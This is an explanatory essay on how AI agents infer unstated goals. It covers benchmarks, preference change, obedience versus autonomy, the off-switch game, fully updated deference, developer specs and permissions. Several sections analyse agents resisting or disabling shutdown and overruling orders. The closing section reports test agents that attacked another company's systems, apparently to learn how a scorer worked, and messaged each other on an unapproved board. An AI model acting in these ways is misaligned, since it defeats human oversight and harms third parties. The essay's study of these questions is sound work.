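A person will object to a wrong plan only if she looks at it, recognises what is wrong with it and thinks it worth mentioning. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 70% and 60%, she will object only 21% of the time.

Agents do badly with users who leave mistakes uncorrected. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and revise instructions for simulated users, looking for behaviour that made a particular agent fail at tasks it could still have completed. These users gave few details, revealed requests one at a time, or did not correct a wrong assumption. With them, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points in all 12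 areas tested.

In one case, the user wants a program that describes the weather from the temperature and wind speed. The agent asks in one message about units, the thresholds for words like "cold", and the form of the answer. The user says that the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase will do. The agent takes this as permission to invent the thresholds, and its program describes a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3 as "freezing with a light breeze", when the right answer was "cold and gentle". The user had definite thresholds in mind and would have given them if the agent had asked for them again.

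These drops measure the combined effect of whole sets of behaviour, so they don't show how much harm uncorrected assumptions cause on their own. The method also searches for difficult users and doesn't estimate how common they are. The size of the effect depended heavily on which model played the user. In the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 also played the user, but by less than 5 points when either of two other models played the user with the same instructions. The failures do seem real, since people who reviewed 150 of them found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143.

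If an agent knows that a person has seen its plan and usually speaks up, the person's silence can make the agent slightly more confident that it inferred the goal correctly. That may be enough to justify moving a folder to another disk, but silence isn't approval for anything permanent.

### Recovering in the middle of a conversation

A language model may not recover from a wrong guess even when the person supplies the missing information. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared requests given all at once with the same requests revealed bit by bit. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the request was revealed gradually. Most of the loss came from models becoming less consistent, not from a lower best performance. They made assumptions early, attempted a full answer too soon, and then relied on that answer as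 more information came in. Those models are now old, but much newer ones also had trouble in Xie and colleagues' tests when users revealed requests one at a time.

Users can also change their minds without announcing it. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built this into a benchmark of shopping and customer-service tasks. The simulated user's first request is incomplete or mistaken, and her goal may change later, sometimes because the agent's own question made her reconsider. She won't state the new goal in full unless the agent asks. She also has limited patience, which every question uses up and a rejected proposal uses up faster. The table compares an agent that never asked with the best result among ten that could, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

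| Tasks | Success, never asked | Success, best that asked | Success after a change, never asked | Success after a change, best that asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 53% | 58% | 46% | 53% |
| Retail service | 50% | 72% | 33% | 62% |
| Airline service | 47% | 59% | 29% | 41% |

Asking helped most in retail service, but even there the best agent failed in more than a third of the cases where the goal had changed. (The airline figures varied a lot between runs.)

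Some agents failed because they were still pursuing the old goal. In the shopping tasks, the rate of such failures was 9.7% for the agent that never asked and 4.4% to 8.5% for the others. The agent with the lowest rate also had the lowest overall success, 46%, because it learned very little of what the user wanted in the first place.

To see whether this happens outside simulations, Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from an unnamed working agent platform. Two judges agreed that 23.7% of the sessions showed some mismatch between what users said and what they intended. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. The data are private, so outsiders can't check the figure.

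To help an agent recover, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) had a second model check the conversation at each turn for requests that were ambiguous or that the agent couldn't fulfil. When it found one, it inserted a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning, such as recording the ambiguity and putting off the action, or passing the user to a human. This substantially improved task success without changing the agent's training or standing instructions. The method can't help with a wrong inference that doesn't show up in the conversation.

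### Wrong inferences in an assistant's memory

A wrong inference does more damage if the agent saves it. Suppose the agent sees in March that three finished projects were removed from the drive, and writes in its memory, "The team wants finished projects archived." By September it has no record that this was a guess based on three folders. It treats the note as fact, acts on it, and counts the lack of complaints as further evidence.

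An agent's confidence in an inferred goal can grow without any evidence if it treats silence as approval. Suppose an agent that moves items to an archive starts out 70% sure of the goal and assumes that someone would object to a wrong move 10% of the time. After twenty moves without an objection, it will be 95% sure. If nobody ever looks at the archive, it should still be 70% sure.

In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, models did worse with swapped user profiles than with no profile. A single wrong note may do less harm. Memory can also help. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, an agent that kept a ledger of the user's intent asked better-targeted questions than one that asked questions without a ledger, and had slightly fewer failures from outdated goals (6.8% compared with 8.4%).

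A safer note would record that the agent inferred the goal, when it did so, and which three folders it relied on. If the team member later explains that those projects had been archived by mistake, the agent can find the conclusion that depended on them and withdraw it. The date also helps when goals change, because evidence from March may be good evidence of what the team wanted then, even if the team now wants something else.

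### Errors that make themselves true

An agent can also act on a wrong goal until it becomes the right one. Suppose the agent that orders the man's groceries wrongly infers in January that he wants crisps every night, when he wants to cut down. It keeps the cupboard full. By July he has got used to them, buys more and rates the service highly. With invented ratings out of 10:

| What the agent does | By his preferences in January | By the preferences he would have in July after six months of crisps |
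|---|---|---|
| Helps him cut down | 8 | 4 |
| Keeps the cupboard full | 3 | 9 |

In July, the evidence supports the agent's original inference. An agent trying to get the highest rating in July would even do better by creating the craving, which gets a 9, than by helping him cut down, which gets an 8.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as changing over time, partly because of what the agent does. It shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for changing people in ways they wouldn't want. An agent that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to do this, but can still change someone by accident.

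It is hard to say what the agent should aim for instead. Judging everything by the man's preferences in January would protect him from the agent's influence, but it would also count a genuine change of mind as a mistake. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an agent should pursue when preferences change, and each one either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the agent too cautious.

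Sometimes the person's goal hasn't changed and the agent has only removed the alternatives. If it hides raw footage behind low-resolution previews, people will open the footage less, and the agent may conclude that nobody needs it. It can test this by making the footage easy to find again and seeing whether people use it. With the man and his crisps, offering the old choice again is less informative, because he may have come to prefer them. His purchases from before January are better evidence of what he wanted without the agent's help.

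### Making mistakes easy to find and undo

The most direct fix is for the agent to tell people what goal it has inferred before it acts on it. A list of the twelve folders an agent moved off a team's drive doesn't explain why it moved them. If the agent first says, "I'm assuming that finished projects can leave the drive, and I'm treating Lighthouse as finished because nobody has opened it since March," a team member can correct either assumption separately. Zhou and colleagues suggest reviewing a plan before work begins, since errors at the start often come from poorly communicated goals. Their participants also got lost in long lists of steps, so a few assumptions at the top will probably help more than a complete log.

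People should be able to edit the goal as well as read it. If the team member changes "finished projects" to "finished projects older than two years", the agent should recheck every folder it moved under the old wording, unless it has reason to question the edit. It can do this only if it has recorded which actions depended on which goal. Otherwise she has to correct the same mistake for each folder.

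Finally, the agent should keep its actions reversible for as long as people will probably need to notice a mistake. It can start with steps that are easy to undo and delay permanent ones until someone has checked the result. A recycle bin that empties after thirty days works well for files that people open every week. But if somebody opens the raw footage only about once every eighteen months, the chance that anyone will notice it is gone before the bin empties is roughly one in eighteen. The agent would do better to keep the footage on a cheap disk until the next film is finished.

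## When an inferred goal conflicts with an instruction

Suppose the team member reads the agent's assumptions about the shared drive and replies, "Delete Lighthouse." The agent has seen a message in which the client asks for a new version of that film, so it infers that the team member would regret deleting it. The agent can mention the message and wait for a reply, which does little harm. If she repeats the instruction, the agent has to choose between what she says and what it thinks she wants. *Deference* means following a person's instruction even when the agent infers that the person wants something else.

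People sometimes give mistaken instructions, and an agent that always obeys will carry out those mistakes. But an agent that has misjudged a person's goal will often also misjudge whether to overrule that person's instructions.

### What an obedient agent gives up

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot hears each order, then carries it out or does something else. As in the assistance game, only the person knows the reward function they share, and she sometimes orders the wrong thing. The researchers measured what the robot gains by using its own judgement:

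autonomy advantage = average reward for what the robot does − average reward for what the person ordered

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot's expected reward is at least as high as that of a robot that always obeys, provided it has the right model of the person, updates its belief correctly and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Such a robot can always obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Its eventual gain over an obedient robot is largest with people who make many mistakes, but it takes longer to reach that gain because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

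Suppose the team member gives 100 orders to archive or keep a folder, and ten are mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong name. Each right result scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1. An agent that follows every order scores 90 − 10 = 80. An agent that has learned that she archives old projects and keeps recent ones can correct all ten mistakes and score 100.

Now suppose that 20 of her 90 correct orders are to archive recent projects because the client has cancelled them, and that the agent's model includes only a project's age. The agent treats those orders as slips too. It follows 70 good orders, corrects ten bad ones and overrules 20 good ones, so it scores 60. She would have been better off with the obedient agent, even though this agent scores 100 according to its own model.

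Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. So they recommend including too many features in the model rather than too few.

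They also found a reason to prefer a simpler method of inference, in which the robot ignores its starting probabilities and picks the reward function that makes the orders so far most likely. This robot carries out a person's first order whenever that order would be best under some reward function it can consider. The theoretically optimal robot may refuse even the first order if its starting probabilities count strongly against that order.

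This difference gives the robot a way to test its model. It obeys the first few orders even if it would have chosen differently. For each one, it checks whether the simple method, given only that order, would have chosen the same action. The actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot stays obedient. In the simulations, when features were missing, a robot that ran this test on its first ten orders did better than one that didn't. The two did equally well when no features were missing.

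*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. The test would miss this error. Suppose the agent's log records both archiving and deleting as "remove". The team member archives one folder after another, and the agent predicts every "remove" correctly. It passes the test, begins to act alone, and deletes folders that the team member would have archived.

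### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering is best. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which, but makes the wrong decision with probability e. The three choices are then worth:

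- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If she never makes mistakes, letting her decide is worth 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Letting her decide remains the best choice as long as her error rate is below 0.4.

The threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Letting her decide | Deference wins while e is below |
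|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |

In this example, the agent defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is, so an overconfident agent may act when it should defer. Suppose the agent puts its probability of being right at 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, and she makes mistakes 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.

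Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never has a reason to disable its off switch if the person who can press it always decides correctly. If the robot also thinks its planned action could be either good or bad, it has a positive reason to keep the switch, because the person's decision gives it information about the action. A shutdown caused by lightning would give it no such information. If the robot is certain what the person wants, it will defer only if that person never makes mistakes.

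Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence supports has a stronger reason to defer but makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Designers therefore can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible. An agent that defers because it is uncertain has to be well calibrated.

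### When the agent doubts the wrong thing

An agent can be uncertain about a person's goal and still ignore every order if it is wrong about something it never doubts. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the robot knows it is uncertain which is true. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54.

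A robot with the wrong sign takes the risky action whatever she says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of cases this loses her 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2 to her, so her average is negative whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot values being off at 0 and ignores an instruction to switch off.

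Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised a related objection to assistance games, the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't sure what that colour is. More evidence could settle the colour without making the AI question whether people want paperclips.

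The objection goes as follows:

1. An uncertain agent defers because the person knows something about the goal that it doesn't.
2. It can learn this from her in other ways, for example by watching her and reading her messages.
3. Once it has learned everything it can, her orders tell it nothing new, and it may be better than she is at achieving the goal. It then has no reason to defer.
4. If it can foresee this, it may have a reason to avoid being stopped today.

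The off-switch example illustrates the last step. With an error rate of 0.1, letting the person decide is worth 5. Suppose the agent could instead disable the switch, study her until it knew whether the action was good, and act only if it was. That is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so the agent would disable the switch even though it is now only 60% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility because their results assume that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information.

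One reply is that she gains too, because she gets 6 instead of 5 if the agent learns what she wants. She is worse off only if the agent ends up wrong, perhaps because it never considered her true goal, and that kind of mistake would be a problem for almost any design. This is right about where the harm comes from. But people want an off switch mainly for when the agent is confidently wrong, and an agent that learns only from behaviour can end up that way even with unlimited data.

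If designers made the agent believe that it could never learn what people want, it would learn nothing from an order to stop and would lose its reason to obey. A more hopeful reply is that agents may be far from learning everything they can, and that their uncertainty will be useful until they do, especially if researchers keep improving their models of people.

An agent can also overrule someone long before it has learned everything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an order is among the best under two different goals, hearing it can't make the agent certain which goal is right, even if the person always chooses perfectly. For example, "stop" might be the only good order under the team member's real goal, while "stop" and "continue" are equally good under another. If the agent was 90% sure of the other goal, it will still be 82% sure after she says "stop". The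 agent may therefore overrule her next order, even though "stop" was the best order she could have given.

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Carey instead proposes making the agent obey any order to stop, regardless of its beliefs. In the game with the sign error, the person can first order the safe action. A working robot takes it, which is worth 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action, so she orders it to stop, and the hard-coded rule makes it obey, which is worth 0. With a 10% chance of a fault, her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with a loss without the rule.

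This works only if the robot can't avoid giving her a chance to stop it. A faulty robot will take a different route if it can, because it expects to lose value if she stops it. Designers could give it a large reward for being off, but then even a working robot would switch itself off and be useless. They could instead make the reward for being off exactly equal to what the robot expected to get by continuing. In Carey's game, that works if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even slightly, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

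Carey concludes that stopping an agent should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify. The module should work even if the rest of the program contains serious mistakes, and the agent should have a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one.

Always deferring can also lead to worse outcomes. In the off-switch example, suppose the agent says it is 95% sure and the person makes mistakes 10% of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so deferring loses 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth 3 less than deferring. The agent is 95% confident in both cases, so it can't use its confidence to distinguish them. Deferring every time is better unless the confidence is justified in at least six cases out of seven.

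Obeying an order to stop is also usually safer than obeying an order to do something. If the team member stops a deletion by mistake, the agent can finish it tomorrow, but it can't recover the files if she orders a deletion by mistake. An agent could therefore stop as soon as she says so, but ask her to confirm before it deletes Lighthouse. It could even decline to delete the folder and tell her why, so that she can do it herself. But if it moved the folder and told her it was gone, it would take the decision away from her.

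### What developers' written rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should treat people's unstated goals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, is central to training its Claude models. In it, Anthropic writes that helpfulness doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". The company wants Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions, and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

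The constitution limits that judgement. Even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, it must not undermine people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct it, which includes their ability to stop an action. Anthropic's reason resembles Carey's. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or harmful values that its own reasoning wouldn't reveal. The rule doesn't require Claude to blindly obey users, or even Anthropic.

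Under this rule, Claude defers even when it has no doubt, but the rule isn't a separate module like Carey's. Claude learns it through the same kind of training that might have introduced the mistake, so a failure in training could weaken both Claude's judgement and the safeguard.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

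OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this means understanding what OpenAI, developers and users want and value, instead of following their instructions literally. If a user asks for help comparing job offers, the model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it has to show her that assumption and let her correct it.

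*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the new version of the spec with the previous one. The spec now discusses at length why a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If the model expects that a person might not endorse her request on reflection, it should check with her. That advice fits the order to delete Lighthouse well.

The Spec also limits what a model may infer. A user can ask it to argue from a particular point of view, but it must not adopt one just because it thinks she would like to hear it. And the Spec's rules differ in how much a user can change them:

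| Kind of rule | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| Root-level | Nothing, because only the Spec itself can set these rules |
| User-level | Override the rule by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | Override the rule implicitly |

The October update moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. The agent may now be less careful if the team member tells it that she doesn't mind what else changes on the drive, but the rule still applies if the agent only infers this. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although it may make little difference in practice.

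In the Lighthouse case, both documents would probably lead an agent to mention the client's message before deleting anything. They differ more in approach. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape a model's character. Neither document is evidence of what models actually do. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI about the new Spec.

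### Inferring a goal is not inferring permission

An agent can be right about what a person wants and still not be allowed to do it. Here are some things the agent could do after the team member asks it to free up space:

| Action | Would she like the result? | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| List every folder by size | Probably | Yes, this is an ordinary part of the job |
| Delete old files from the designer's personal folder | Probably | Only if the designer agrees |
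| Raise the storage limit with an administrator's password it found in a document | Almost certainly | Only if whoever runs the system allows it |

More evidence about her goal wouldn't change the answers in the last column. She may badly want the extra storage, but she can't give permission on the administrator's behalf. Even when the decision is hers, she hasn't given permission just because she would probably say yes.

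Agents have to infer some permissions. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space doesn't expect to approve every folder it looks at, and an agent that asked each time would be little use. The agent can reasonably assume that a request covers the ordinary steps needed to carry it out, on files the user has already given it access to. That assumption is much weaker when a step needs new access, affects somebody else's property or can't be undone.

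An explicit limit should carry even more weight. Suppose she tells the agent not to touch the editor's folder, and the agent later becomes 95% sure that the editor no longer needs it. The agent should tell her and leave the folder alone. If the agent could treat its own confidence as permission, the limit would stop working whenever the agent disagreed with it, which is when she meant it to apply. Over 100 such decisions, an agent that was right 95% of the time would delete about five folders that somebody needed.

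OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. CNA says the case showed how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals people give them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved.

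This evidence suggests more strongly that the agents disregarded a limit than that they inferred the wrong goal. They seem to have been pursuing the task, and even if they had better understood what OpenAI wanted from the test, they would not have had permission to enter another company's systems. Some may still have believed they had permission, because a hacking test involves breaking into systems and they may have misjudged where the exercise ended.

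If METR is right about the motive, the agents were also trying to learn more about what counted as success. An agent in the off-switch game can do this by waiting for the person's decision. These agents looked for that information by entering a system they had no right to enter. Making them less certain of their goal might only have given them more reason to do so.
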